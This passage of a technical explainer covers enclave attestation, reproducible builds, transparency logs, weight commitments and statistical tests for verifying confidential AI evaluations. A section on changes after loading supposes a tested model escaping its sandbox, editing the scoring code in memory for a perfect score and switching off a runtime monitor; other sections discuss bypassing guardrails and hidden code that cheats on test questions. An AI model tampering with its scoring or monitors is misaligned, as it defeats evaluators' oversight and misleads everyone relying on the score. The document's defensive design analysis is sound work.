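1. A tool splits the disk image into blocks, hashes each block and combines the hashes into a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose single root hash depends on every block.
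2. The root hash goes into the kernel's start-up parameters.
3. The host hashes the kernel, its parameters and the small file system used early in the boot, and writes these hashes into the firmware file.
4. AMD's security co-processor measures the firmware with the hashes inside it.
5. The firmware hashes the kernel, parameters and file system again and refuses to boot if anything differs.

The host's role in step 3 is harmless because writing in the hash of a different kernel changes the launch measurement. Changing one character in the test program changes the hash of the block that contains it, which changes the root hash, the parameters and every later value up to the signed report.

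These tools need control over the firmware, but Wilke and Scopelliti found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not let customers run their own firmware. *SoK* (2025), a survey of virtual-machine enclaves in public clouds, reports that the launch measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware. An evaluator renting a machine should ask which layers the measurements cover, because a correct firmware hash does not verify the test program.

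### From a hash to source code

If the model owner supplied both the image and its hash, a register that ends at the expected value confirms only that the owner is running the image it chose.

The hash is meaningful only if someone reads the source code and compiles it to check that it produces the same measurement. This requires a reproducible build, which gives bit-identical output to anyone who repeats it from the same source. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution, so not every reader of the score has to check.

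Most enclave software fails this test. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 enclave deployments, 88 of which lacked either public source code or anything to compare a build with. The researchers tried to rebuild the other 27 and matched the measurement for ten, three of them only after the developers supplied missing details.

The causes were often trivial. Microsoft's build server compiled one program, CCF, in a folder called /_w/CCF. That path was stored in the binary, so the same code compiled in any other folder gave a different measurement. For Gramine, a tool for running ordinary programs in SGX, the researchers got a match only after copying the developers' full build environment, including the exact libraries and compiler settings.

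Some projects were designed in ways that made their builds impossible to reproduce. Two of them generate a new certificate at every build and store it in the measured image. The SGX version of Secret Network, a blockchain platform, includes a signature made with an undisclosed key. The double-blind pilot had a similar problem because Google's builds of the guest operating system take private signing keys as inputs. Developers can avoid this by keeping secrets out of the image and sending them in after attestation.

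Developers can also keep the timestamps and folder names constant, and identify every outside library by its hash so that the build cannot use a later version by accident. Tools such as Nix and Bazel enforce this. Among the non-academic projects, three of the seven that used such tools were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 with no identifiable build system. The difference is statistically significant, though teams that choose Nix probably already cared about reproducibility.

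This study's implications for AI evaluations are less clear, because most of the deployments used SGX, where the measured program is small. One developer told the researchers that reproducibility is "virtually impossible to guarantee" for enclaves the size of a whole virtual machine. That seems too pessimistic, since four of the 15 SEV-SNP deployments were reproducible, a higher rate than for SGX. However, none of the three TDX deployments was reproducible.

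Wilde and colleagues mention attestable builds, a proposal by Hugenroth and colleagues, for cases where a build cannot be reproduced. The compiler runs in an enclave, which signs a statement linking the source to the resulting binary's hash. Outsiders don't have to rebuild anything, but they have to trust a second enclave.

### Reference values and transparency logs

Whoever rebuilds the software can publish the resulting measurements as reference values. A transparency log is harder to manipulate than a web page, whose owner can change the values overnight or show different visitors different ones. The log also uses a Merkle tree, with software releases in place of disk blocks. If the operator later removes or changes an entry, the root hash changes, and anyone who kept the old root can prove that the log was altered.

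Google used such a log for a system that computes statistics on data from people's phones. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes how the company signs the hash of each enclave program and publishes the signature in Rekor, a log run by an independent nonprofit. Phones accept only logged programs, so an outsider who watches the log for entries under Google's key sees every program that a phone could accept.

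The operator could still show the evaluator one log and the model owner another, each apparently complete and consistent. According to *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), readers have to compare what they see or rely on independent witnesses to detect this, and someone must also ensure that all relevant events get into the log that users inspect. The log is also no use if the key broker accepts software that isn't in it.

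Even if nobody has read the code, the log fixes which binary the publisher released, and the publisher can't deny it later. This makes it risky to give one victim a secret version, which was already the aim of *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017), a proposal for logging Linux software packages. It does not make the software safe. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) similarly says that a log doesn't guarantee that anyone inspected the software, but stops an operator from deploying a malicious build and hiding it. If someone later finds a line in the test program that leaks questions, the log will help to establish which evaluations to distrust, but the questions will already have leaked.

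WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs AI features on private messages, shows how a log can work without a reproducible build. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the app checks the enclave's measurements against a third-party log before it connects. But Trail of Bits' security review, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), found that outsiders could not reproduce the enclave image, which hindered independent review. They therefore could not confirm that an image in the log came from the source code an auditor had read.

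### The parts that stay closed

Outsiders cannot rebuild the lowest layers because their code is closed. These layers include microcode, which controls how the processor carries out instructions, and the firmware of the security co-processor that signs AMD's reports. Outsiders have to rely on the manufacturer's signature instead. On TDX machines, a loader from Intel checks the signature on the TDX firmware before installing it and records the firmware's measurement and security version number.

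Trask and colleagues argue that relying on this signature adds no new party to trust, because the same manufacturer already certifies the key behind every attestation report. They add that a machine cannot misreport which version it has. Wilke and Scopelliti explain that on AMD chips, the key that signs reports depends on the version numbers of the firmware and microcode. Old and new firmware therefore sign with different keys, and a verifier can tell them apart.

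A signature shows only who released the firmware. The Fabricked attack showed that properly signed firmware can still have serious flaws. Reproducible builds higher in the software stack don't help a reader who distrusts the manufacturer.

### What to remove from the image

An image can be open source, reproducible and logged, and still have a way in for an administrator. Several features that are normal on a server have to go before an evaluation:

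- **Remote login.** The usual service for this is SSH. SNPGuard deletes the SSH keys from its unencrypted image and makes new ones inside the enclave, which suits a single owner who wants to log in. In an evaluation neither side should be able to, so the service itself has to go. Trask and colleagues also disable the keyboard, mouse and screen.
- **Debug mode.** This setting lets the host inspect the enclave's memory. It is set at launch, outside the image, so the verifier has to look for it in the attestation report.
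- **Outbound network access.** The enclave needs a channel for receiving the files and returning the score, and nothing more. In WhatsApp's system, according to heise online's *Writing Help*, the security firm NCC Group found unnecessary network interfaces that a compromised host could have used to extract data.
- **Settings read after measurement.** WhatsApp's enclaves loaded environment variables, which are named settings that programs read at start-up, after the measurement had been taken. An attacker could use them to inject code without changing the hash. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) draws the lesson that developers should never trust data outside the measurement. Settings belong in the measured image, or the program must check them strictly.

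The WhatsApp review contained 28 findings, eight of them high-severity, and Meta fixed most of the critical ones before launch. One finding that bears directly on AI evaluations was that the system stored its models as pickle files, which can run commands when a Python program opens them. If the 1,000-question test accepted pickle files, the model owner could hide a program among the weights, which the measurements do not cover. A file format that can hold only numbers avoids the problem.

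### Hiding part of the code

So far, the evaluator could read everything in the enclave except the weights. A model owner may refuse this because inference code, the code that runs the model, can reveal a commercial model's design. An evaluator may also want to hide its scoring method.

Trask and colleagues propose a compromise based on how such code is built. A secret design is made of functions that call smaller functions, and at some level these are no longer secret. For example, adding two tables of numbers in PyTorch, a widely used open library, reveals no secrets and sends nothing over the network. If hidden code calls only functions like that one, it has no direct way to send the questions out.

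A tool called syft-restrict checks this inside the enclave. The model owner submits its code with some parts redacted, and the tool checks every function call in those parts against an allow-list. The evaluator receives the readable parts with attested confirmation that the redacted parts passed, and approves or rejects the whole submission. An evaluator can redact its own code in the same way.

An earlier academic paper, *In Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance*, similarly proposed checking inside an enclave whether a secret program obeys a data owner's privacy rules, without exposing the program.

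An allow-list check can miss leaks through permitted channels. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a related design that inspects the connections a hidden component declares and blocks all others, but does not limit the content sent through approved ones. In the 1,000-question test, hidden inference code could encode a question in the wording of an answer, which would leak the question if the model owner sees the answers. Using only function calls on the list, the code could also leak a question through timing. It might add numbers for a little longer whenever the next bit of the question is 1, and a model owner that is also the host could measure the delay.

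The allow-list check addresses only leaks, so the evaluator also cannot use it to rule out cheating. Hidden code made entirely of approved arithmetic could still recognise known test questions and return stored answers.

The list needs to be strict, because including a function that opens pickle files would let the hidden code run almost anything. Python also lets a program build a function's name while it runs, so a checker that only scans the text for forbidden names would be easy to fool. Trask and colleagues report no test of syft-restrict against someone trying to cheat. In their pilot, rewriting all of Gemini's code to use only open-library functions was too much work, so the evaluator accepted a check that covered only part of it.

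Human approval cannot replace such a check. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), a security advisory, describes a flaw in PySyft, the software both sides use to submit and approve code. In versions up to 0.9.5, the server ran approved code without checking it for dangerous operations or isolating it properly. The pilot used a later version, 0.10, but the flaw shows that security can depend heavily on whether a tired reviewer notices dangerous code before approving it.

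### Proof that a safety filter ran

A public program that controls a secret one has uses beyond benchmarks. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to guardrails, which are filters that check an AI agent's actions or answers for safety. A developer may claim to use a well-known guardrail but skip it to save time. Users can't tell, and the developer doesn't want to publish its agent so that they can check.

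The enclave first loads and measures an open-source wrapper program that contains the guardrail. It then loads the developer's private agent, whose inputs and outputs all pass through the wrapper. For each answer, the enclave produces an attestation report containing the wrapper's measurement $m$ and a hash $d = H(x, r)$ of the user's request $x$ and the response $r$. The user compares $m$ with the value for the public code and recomputes $d$. If both match, the user knows that this wrapper handled this request and gave this response. An evaluation works the same way, with the test program in place of the wrapper and the secret model in place of the agent.

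Jin and colleagues ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an Amazon Nitro enclave. They altered a line of the guardrail, a byte of the report or the response, and the user's check caught the change in all 210 attempts. This confirms that the system was put together correctly, but the result is expected because hashes and signatures are designed to catch such changes. Responses and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer than without an enclave.

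The harder attacks don't change the measured code. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer supply only prompt text, not executable code. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and find inputs that fool it. Even without an attacker, the content filter they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe examples, so a valid proof that the filter ran is weak evidence that the answer is safe.

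The language models in this experiment ran outside the enclave, behind commercial APIs. The proof covers the wrapper's call to Llama Guard but not the computation that produced the verdict.

### Changes after loading

All of these methods depend on measurements that the hardware normally takes when software loads. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that the signed measurement in SEV-SNP describes the initial state of the virtual machine. *PS-UIE* (2026) warns that software inside the enclave may later load new kernel modules, start services or bring in new executable code, so that the running system no longer matches the one the verifier approved. A report requested after such a change would still contain the old launch measurement, with a new nonce and a valid signature.

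TDX's four extendable registers help only partly, because they change only when software updates them. Software can add the hash of a new module before running it, but if an attacker changes the test program directly in memory, no module is loaded and no register changes.

Ordinary measured boot does not detect a model tampering with its test as it runs, so it would not provide the safeguard that Trask and colleagues suggest for testing very capable models, for instance on hacking. They speculate that if a model tried to alter its test harness, its weights or the sandbox confining it, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. But if a model broke out of its sandbox and edited the scoring code in memory so that every answer counted as correct, the measurements would not change, the test would finish, and the enclave would sign a score of 1,000 out of 1,000.

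SNPGuard's disk protection checks each block against the Merkle tree whenever the system reads it, and the kernel stops the machine if the block has changed. This catches a host that tampers with the disk during the test. If a model inside the enclave tried to edit a file on the disk, the edit would fail because the disk is read-only. However, SNPGuard copies some folders into ordinary memory so that programs can write to them, and the Merkle tree does not protect those copies.

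If the model changed the stored image and someone restarted the enclave from it, the new measurement would not match the expected value, but the enclave would not halt by itself. A key broker would have to detect the mismatch and withhold the keys.

To catch changes in memory, the enclave needs a monitor that keeps hashing the code while it runs. *PDRIMA* (2025), a design for Arm chips, does this at set intervals, hashing only the parts that should never change and comparing the hashes with a baseline. If they differ, it blocks the operation or raises an alert, depending on the policy. A monitor like this could cover the scoring code, and in principle the weights, but not the running tally of correct answers, which legitimately changes during the evaluation. It would also miss changes to the code that a model made and reversed between two checks.

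The monitor must be protected from the model, or the model could switch it off. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) keeps the measuring code and its records in a separate memory domain that the measured program cannot write to. The design also has to rule out less direct attacks, such as tricking a trusted service into producing false evidence. SEV-SNP has four privilege levels inside each virtual machine, which would allow a similar separation, with the monitor at the most privileged level and the model at a lower one.

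The prediction by Trask and colleagues would therefore hold if a protected monitor covered the altered part, checked it in time and was set to stop the machine. Attestation does not include such a monitor by default, and their paper does not describe one in the pilot. The risk is small in a question-and-answer test, because the model only returns text and has no tools for editing anything. A hacking test gives the model a command line, so the evaluator would do better to run the model's tools in one virtual machine and the scoring code in another. A model that breaks out of its sandbox would then still have no access to the score.

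## Proving which model was tested

The enclave's measurements do not cover the weights, so the test program has to identify the model. It does this with a model commitment, a published hash that fixes a set of weights without revealing them. The parties have to agree on what counts as the same model before computing the hash, because the weights are only one of several things that determine the model's answers.

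### What "the same model" includes

A reader who sees a score of 870 out of 1,000 will probably assume that the model on sale would score about the same. The table lists the parts that could differ between the test and the product.

| Part | What it does | How an accurate report can mislead if it leaves this out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | The owner tests one version and sells another |
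| Numerical precision | Sets how many bits each weight takes up | The owner tests at 16 bits and serves customers a 4-bit copy |
| Adapters | Add a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour | The main weights match, but an adapter used only in the test makes the model refuse more requests |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into tokens | An altered tokenizer removes certain words before they reach the model |
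| System prompt | Puts hidden instructions before the user's text | In the test, the prompt tells the model to refuse all questions about chemistry |
| Sampling settings | Control how randomly the model picks each token; the main one is called temperature | The owner tests at a low temperature and serves at a high one |
| Outside filters | Block some requests or answers | A filter produced the refusals, and customers get the model without it |

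Providers often quantize a model, storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory, and the change is easy to overlook because the model keeps its name. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several models with their 8-bit copies. On the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B scored 20.4% and its 8-bit copy scored 15.2%, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 35.6% in both forms. A reader therefore can't correct for quantization by applying the same adjustment to every model's score.

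A system prompt can make a model look like a different one. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried their statistical test for swapped models on an online service that openly adds its own system prompt to requests. They classified the service as using the weights it claimed to use, but the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones.

Published designs don't always include every item in the table. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation record for language models that contains hashes of the model, tokenizer, test data and resulting metric, together with the GPU's attestation report. The record has no entry for the system prompt or sampling settings. If the measured software fixes these, its hash covers them, but if they arrive with the request, a reader cannot recover them from the record.

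One remedy is a manifest, a short file that lists a hash or a value for every part in the table. The owner commits to the manifest's hash, and that hash changes if any part changes. Others could guess a short system prompt and confirm the guess by hashing it, so the owner attaches a long random number to the prompt before hashing it, and reveals both if a dispute arises.

### Committing to 1.488 terabytes of weights

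Suppose the model has 744 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, so its weights take up 1.488 TB. The owner could hash all of this in one pass. A Merkle tree, the same structure that protects disk images and transparency logs, has two advantages: many processors can share the work, and the owner can later prove something about a single piece of the model. The procedure is as follows:

1. The owner writes the weights to a file in a fixed order, with the name, shape and number format of each table of weights.
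2. It splits the file into blocks of 4 MiB, or 4,194,304 bytes. This gives about 355,000 blocks.
3. It hashes each block with SHA-256, which produces 32 bytes per block.
4. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, leaving about 177,000 hashes, and repeats this until one hash is left. Because $2^{18}$ is 262,144 and $2^{19}$ is 524,288, this takes 19 rounds, so the tree is 19 levels deep. The last hash is the root.
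5. The owner publishes the root before the test, ideally in a transparency log that fixes the date.
6. Inside the enclave, the test program decrypts the weights and recomputes the root from the bytes it loads. If the result differs from the published root, the program stops.
7. The program includes the root in the signed result, next to the score and the hash of the questions.

To prove that a block belongs to the model, the owner supplies the block and one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree. These hashes total 19 × 32 = 608 bytes. The checker hashes the block, combines the result with each neighbour in turn and compares the final value with the root. An owner could use this proof to show a regulator one disputed part of the model while keeping the rest secret.

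The prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues took about 27 seconds to hash the 15 GB of weights in Llama-3.1-8B. At that speed, hashing 1.488 TB would take around 45 minutes, although several processor cores working on different blocks could shorten this. The enclave has to hash the weights only once each time it loads the model.

SHA-256 itself is unlikely to fail, but Gloria Z warns that a bad hashing scheme can give two very different models the same hash. This can happen when the rule for writing out the weights is vague. For example, if an owner tries to hide the model's design by hashing only a list of numbers, a three-by-four table and a two-by-six table with the same twelve numbers in the same order will have the same hash. It can also happen when the program hashes the weights too early. If it hashes the 16-bit weights and then quantizes them with settings that nobody measured,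 the commitment identifies the 16-bit model rather than the quantized model that was tested.

The program must also hash the same bytes it uses. If it hashes a file on the host's disk and then reads the file again to load the model, the host can swap the file in between. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) prevents this with a modified file-opening function that hashes each file while reading it into the enclave's memory.

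### Model signing and property attestation

A commitment lets people check whether two sets of weights are identical, but anyone can publish a hash. In model signing, a model's owner signs the manifest with a private key to show that the model comes from them. Someone who downloads an open model from a third party can then check that it is the publisher's unaltered version. The signature is not evidence of quality, and an owner can sign any number of different versions.

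Some statements about a model need more than the owner's signature. According to Duddu and colleagues, developers can submit a model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which computes certain metrics and signs the results. This works only if the developer is willing to hand over the model, and only for metrics the site can compute.

Property attestation replaces the trusted site with an enclave, which runs a computation and signs a statement about what went in and what came out. Laminator, which its designers call the first framework for doing this with machine learning, runs on Intel SGX. For an accuracy test, the signed statement has the form

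$$\text{Sign}\big(h(M),\ h(D),\ a\big)$$

where $h(M)$ is the hash of the model, $h(D)$ the hash of the test data and $a$ the accuracy. Other statements link a model to its training data and settings, or link one input, one model and one output.

A reader can join two statements that contain the same hash. If one shows that a set of weights came from training on a particular dataset, and another shows that the same weights scored 87%, the reader can connect the score to the dataset without seeing the weights or the data. In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan points out that a chain of such statements often breaks because developers usually clean a dataset before training on it, which changes its hash. The chain then needs another attested step to show that the cleaned dataset came from the original.

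Attesting to a whole test adds little to its running time. In Laminator the increase was at most 0.35%, though the largest model had fewer than 15 million parameters. PAL\*M extends the method to language models on a TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100. Running Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, took 7.93 minutes with attestation and 7.73 minutes without it in the same enclave. The overhead rose from 2.5% to 11% when the test data stayed on the host's disk, because the program then had to hash each record as it read it.

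Attesting to every answer separately takes much longer. For Laminator's smallest model, the hardware took about 29 milliseconds to produce a report, while the model took less than one millisecond to answer. Signing each answer with the enclave's own key, which the hardware attests to only once, cut the added time to under one millisecond.

### The tested model and the deployed model

A customer who starts using the model a month after the test also can't tell whether it is the model that was tested, because the score of 870 is tied to a commitment and the customer sees only a product name.

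In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Beresford and colleagues deal with this by running the public service in an enclave as well. The serving enclave fetches the test's attestation from a transparency log, hashes the weights, and stops if they are not the tested ones. The user's software checks the enclave's report before it sends a prompt. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the test result, the prompt and the answer. If a model that passed a safety test gives a harmful answer, the user can take this statement to a regulator.

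Their design allows one difference between the two models. Their enclave could not hold the full model, so they tested a 4-bit copy and added an attested step that proves the copy came from the original. They argue that testing the copy is a valid approximation, but their results make this doubtful. The 4-bit copy scored 51.4% on MMLU, while a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU scored 58.9%. Some of that gap comes from a difference in how much text the model could process at once. Still, an approximation that understates a model's ability could be dangerous when testing whether it can help build weapons.

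Even with the full model in both enclaves, a report covers only the enclave that produced it. Gloria Z notes that the host can start another enclave with a different model on the same machine, and that neither enclave can inspect the other. A provider could serve the tested model to customers whose software checks the report and a cheaper model to everyone else. Each customer's software therefore has to check its own connection. If the provider also wrote that software, someone independent should confirm that it does the check.

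Providers can revise a system prompt or a filter at any time without changing the weights, and each revision changes the hash of the manifest. Because the manifest lists the parts separately, a provider can show that only the system prompt has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the old score applies. The score on a mathematics test probably does, but a test of which requests the model refuses would need to be repeated.

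### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Some methods for checking a model's identity don't need an enclave. One is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. The model's owner runs the model and computes a proof that the committed weights produce a given output from a given input. The checker never sees the weights and doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so that many machines can work on it in parallel. It also has the checker compare the commitment to the weights with the model's announced identity.

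These proofs take a long time to compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the 2024 system zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to check it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, *DiFR* (2025) gives a proving time of 803 seconds and cites an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer.

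That estimate looks too pessimistic because it assumes a separate proof for every token. Once the whole answer exists, the prover can run many tokens through the model in one pass. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves that training took place, covers 512 tokens in a single proof. Each proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with between one and two billion parameters and 131 seconds for the largest model tested, which has 13 billion. If a proof of inference took as long, 1,000 question-and-answer pairs of up to 512 tokens each would take about 36 hours on the 13-billion-parameter model, which would be acceptable for an evaluator. However, the 744-billion-parameter model is 57 times larger than the largest model tested.

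Checking only part of the computation is faster. In the lightweight protocol, the prover commits to all the intermediate values in a Merkle tree, then reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes 12 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM takes several minutes for the first step and a few seconds for the second. But the proof is about 3.4 MB and contains some of the model's weights, so repeated checks would gradually expose a secret model.

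Zero-knowledge proofs also resolve only half of the original deadlock. The owner has to run the model to produce the proof, so it sees all 1,000 questions.

### Running the test again

If the weights are public, the evaluator can download them, check the root and repeat the test on its own machine without showing anyone the questions. But the new answers will probably not match the old ones word for word, because it is hard to run a language model exactly the same way twice.

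The cause is rounding. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits but have the same problem, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests they are processing together. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

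This happens even when the model always picks the most likely token. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts with this setting to online services running Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and compared the answers with those from their own copies of the models. The outputs never matched exactly.

Someone who controls the whole setup can avoid small numerical differences between runs. Mei and colleagues process one text at a time with deterministic GPU routines and get bit-identical results on every run. Commercial providers, however, process many requests together because it is cheaper. *DiFR* and similar methods check a provider's work while allowing for such differences, but they need the provider's cooperation.

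Comparing benchmark scores is often sufficient. If a model's chance of answering correctly averages 87% over 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of its score is at most $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.87 \times 0.13} \approx 10.6$, and that of the difference between two runs is at most about 15. The real variation is probably smaller, because a model gets many questions right every time or wrong every time. A score of 860 on a second run is therefore compatible with a published score of 870, but a score of 780 is strong evidence that something was different. This comparison would not detect a swap to a quantized copy that loses only five questions.

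The model commitment avoids this uncertainty because the enclave hashes the weights rather than the answers, so two runs can produce different text and still have the same root.

### Spotting a swapped model from its answers

Customers of a hosted model usually see only its text output. A provider could save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model, and outsiders have developed statistical tests to detect this.

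Let $f$ be the share of answers that the provider swaps and $d$ the chance that a checker recognises a swapped answer. A single sampled answer then reveals the swap with probability $fd$, and $n$ independent answers all fail to reveal it with probability $(1-fd)^n$. The chance of detection is

$$1-(1-fd)^n$$

If the provider swaps 10% of its answers and the checker recognises half of those, the chance of detecting at least one swap in 60 samples is $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. If the provider swaps only 1%, the checker needs about 600 samples for the same chance.

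The formula assumes that honest answers never look suspicious. If each honest answer had a 1% chance of looking suspicious, a checker who sampled 60 answers would wrongly accuse an honest provider 45% of the time. A practical test has to count suspicious answers and accuse the provider only if the count exceeds a threshold, which makes the test less sensitive.

The test by Mei and colleagues works this way, and requires a local copy of the claimed model:

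1. The checker runs every returned answer through the local copy and measures how improbable each token was. This gives each answer a score,
$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$
where $s_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$ (a number that rises as the token becomes less probable), and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal that the claimed model would produce at that point.
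2. The checker looks for the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch centre on zero. An honest provider's undisclosed settings tend to shift all the answers together, so this step removes most of their effect.
3. It counts the answers that still score above 3. For a batch of 200, it flags the provider if the count exceeds a threshold of between 5 and 8, depending on the model and the length of the answers. The researchers set the thresholds by running the claimed model themselves under many legitimate settings.

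The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 ordinary services that the researchers treated as honest. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. The table gives the chance of detection when 10% of the answers sold as Qwen3.8-27B came from another model.

| Model behind the swapped answers | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
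| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The test is good at detecting a model from another family but unreliable when the substitute is a close relative. It did worst on long answers from the previous release on the developer's own platform, where it caught at most 7% of swaps even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. The researchers simulated the swaps by mixing real answers from the other models with answers they had generated themselves.

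Quantized copies are even harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of 8-bit copies from those of the original models, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Several services in the study by Mei and colleagues ran 4-bit copies. The test almost never flagged them on short answers, and it flagged them in 0% to 53% of audits on long ones. A checker has much stronger evidence if the service also returns the probability of each token, but a provider can stop returning the probabilities.

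A dishonest provider can also detect benchmark questions, send them to the real model and use the cheaper one for everything else, as Cai and colleagues describe. The checker's sample then contains no swapped answers, however large it is. Checkers are more likely to catch the swap with prompts that look like ordinary use, such as the real chat conversations that Mei and colleagues included.

Outsiders have no copy of a closed model, so they cannot run this test or repeat the evaluation on their own machines. They depend on the owner to provide a zero-knowledge proof or an attestation report. The report takes far less computation to produce. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on an H100 in confidential mode, the service handled 15% fewer tokens per second with one request at a time and less than 3% fewer with 64 at once.

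## Checking the attestation report before sending anything secret

The approved software has a known measurement, and the model has a published commitment. Before either party sends a decryption key, somebody has to check that the enclave at the other end of the connection is the one they agreed on. The check is a series of comparisons, each of which stops a particular error or fraud.

### Four roles

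The usual names for the parties come from RFC 9334, a document by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards. Four of its roles matter here:

- The attester produces evidence about itself. In the 1,000-question test this is the enclave, and the evidence is its attestation report.
- The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and a policy, and gives a result.
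- The relying party acts on the result. The test has two of them, because the model owner decides whether to release the weights and the evaluator decides whether to release the questions.
- The endorser vouches for the attester's hardware. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA do this by certifying the keys in their chips.

An evaluator that does its own checking of the report is both verifier and relying party, but the two jobs are different. The verifier establishes facts, for example that this is a genuine TDX enclave with debugging off. The relying party decides whether those facts are enough to trust the machine with its secret. An evaluator might accept slightly old firmware for questions it plans to publish next month, while the owner of frontier model weights might refuse the same machine.

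### One exchange, check by check

The verifier starts by sending a nonce. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the report that comes back in its simplest form as

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}\big(\text{Hash}(Code),\ nonce\big)$$

where $sk$ is the secret signing key in the hardware. The verifier has to choose the nonce itself and choose a new one each time. Otherwise the host can replay old evidence, which the IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) defines as evidence that no longer matches the attester's actual state.

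A real report has more fields than the formula. It contains the measurements, the firmware version numbers, settings such as debug mode, and 64 bytes called the report data. The software in the enclave fills in the report data, including the nonce. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft still in progress, points out that AMD's firmware signs the report data without interpreting it, so the verifier has to check what it contains. The draft lists a case where this check failed: Cocos AI, a system for running AI in enclaves, could accept AMD reports whose report data was empty or missing. Its developers published an advisory in August 2026 with a severity score of 9.1 out of 10.

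Next the verifier checks the signature and follows the certificate chain to a root key it already holds. Otherwise it would accept a fake report from anyone who copied the approved measurements and signed them with their own key.

The verifier also checks the manufacturer's revocation list so that it doesn't accept keys known to be stolen. If it can't download the list, it has to refuse the report. Otherwise, a host that controls the network could get a revoked key accepted by blocking the download.

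The firmware check compares each component's version number with a minimum in the policy. Each component must meet its own minimum, because new microcode does not fix outdated firmware in the security co-processor. The evaluator takes the minimums from the manufacturers' security advisories and raises them when a new advisory appears. The Fabricked attack on AMD chips shows why this check should come before the remaining ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the researchers could both forge reports and switch on debug mode after attestation without the enclave detecting it. If a chip has vulnerable firmware, the evaluator therefore cannot rely on a correct measurement or a "debug off" setting.

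If the firmware is recent enough, the verifier checks that debug mode is off, because debug mode lets the host read the questions even when the measurements are correct.

Then the verifier compares the measurements with the reference values. Without this comparison, it knows only that some program is running in a genuine enclave. An incomplete comparison is also dangerous. In August 2026, Edgeless Systems published a critical advisory for Contrast, its product for running containers in enclaves, because the policies its tool generated did not detect every substituted image.

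The measurements cover different layers on different clouds. Suzaki (2026), in *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample*, found that attestation on every cloud he examined shows that the software runs on confidential hardware, but covers the virtual TPM on only some of them. A virtual TPM is a software imitation of a security chip and can record the later stages of the boot. Whether the storage is encrypted remained unknown. If the test program's hash is in a virtual TPM, the verifier also needs to know who controls that TPM's keys. Sardar (2025), in *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing*, raised this as an open question about Microsoft Azure. If the cloud company controls the keys, the verifier has to trust the company for the evidence about the test program.

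In the last step, the evaluator decides whether to send the questions, and should refuse if even one check fails. The refusal must also block access to the questions, because a warning is no use if they have already gone out. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, advises users to tie the decryption of sensitive data to attestation cryptographically.

### The GPU's own report

For a large model, the verifier repeats these steps for the GPU's separate report. It also has to confirm that confidential mode is on, because a genuine NVIDIA chip in ordinary mode would pass the certificate check, and the host could copy the weights from the chip's memory.

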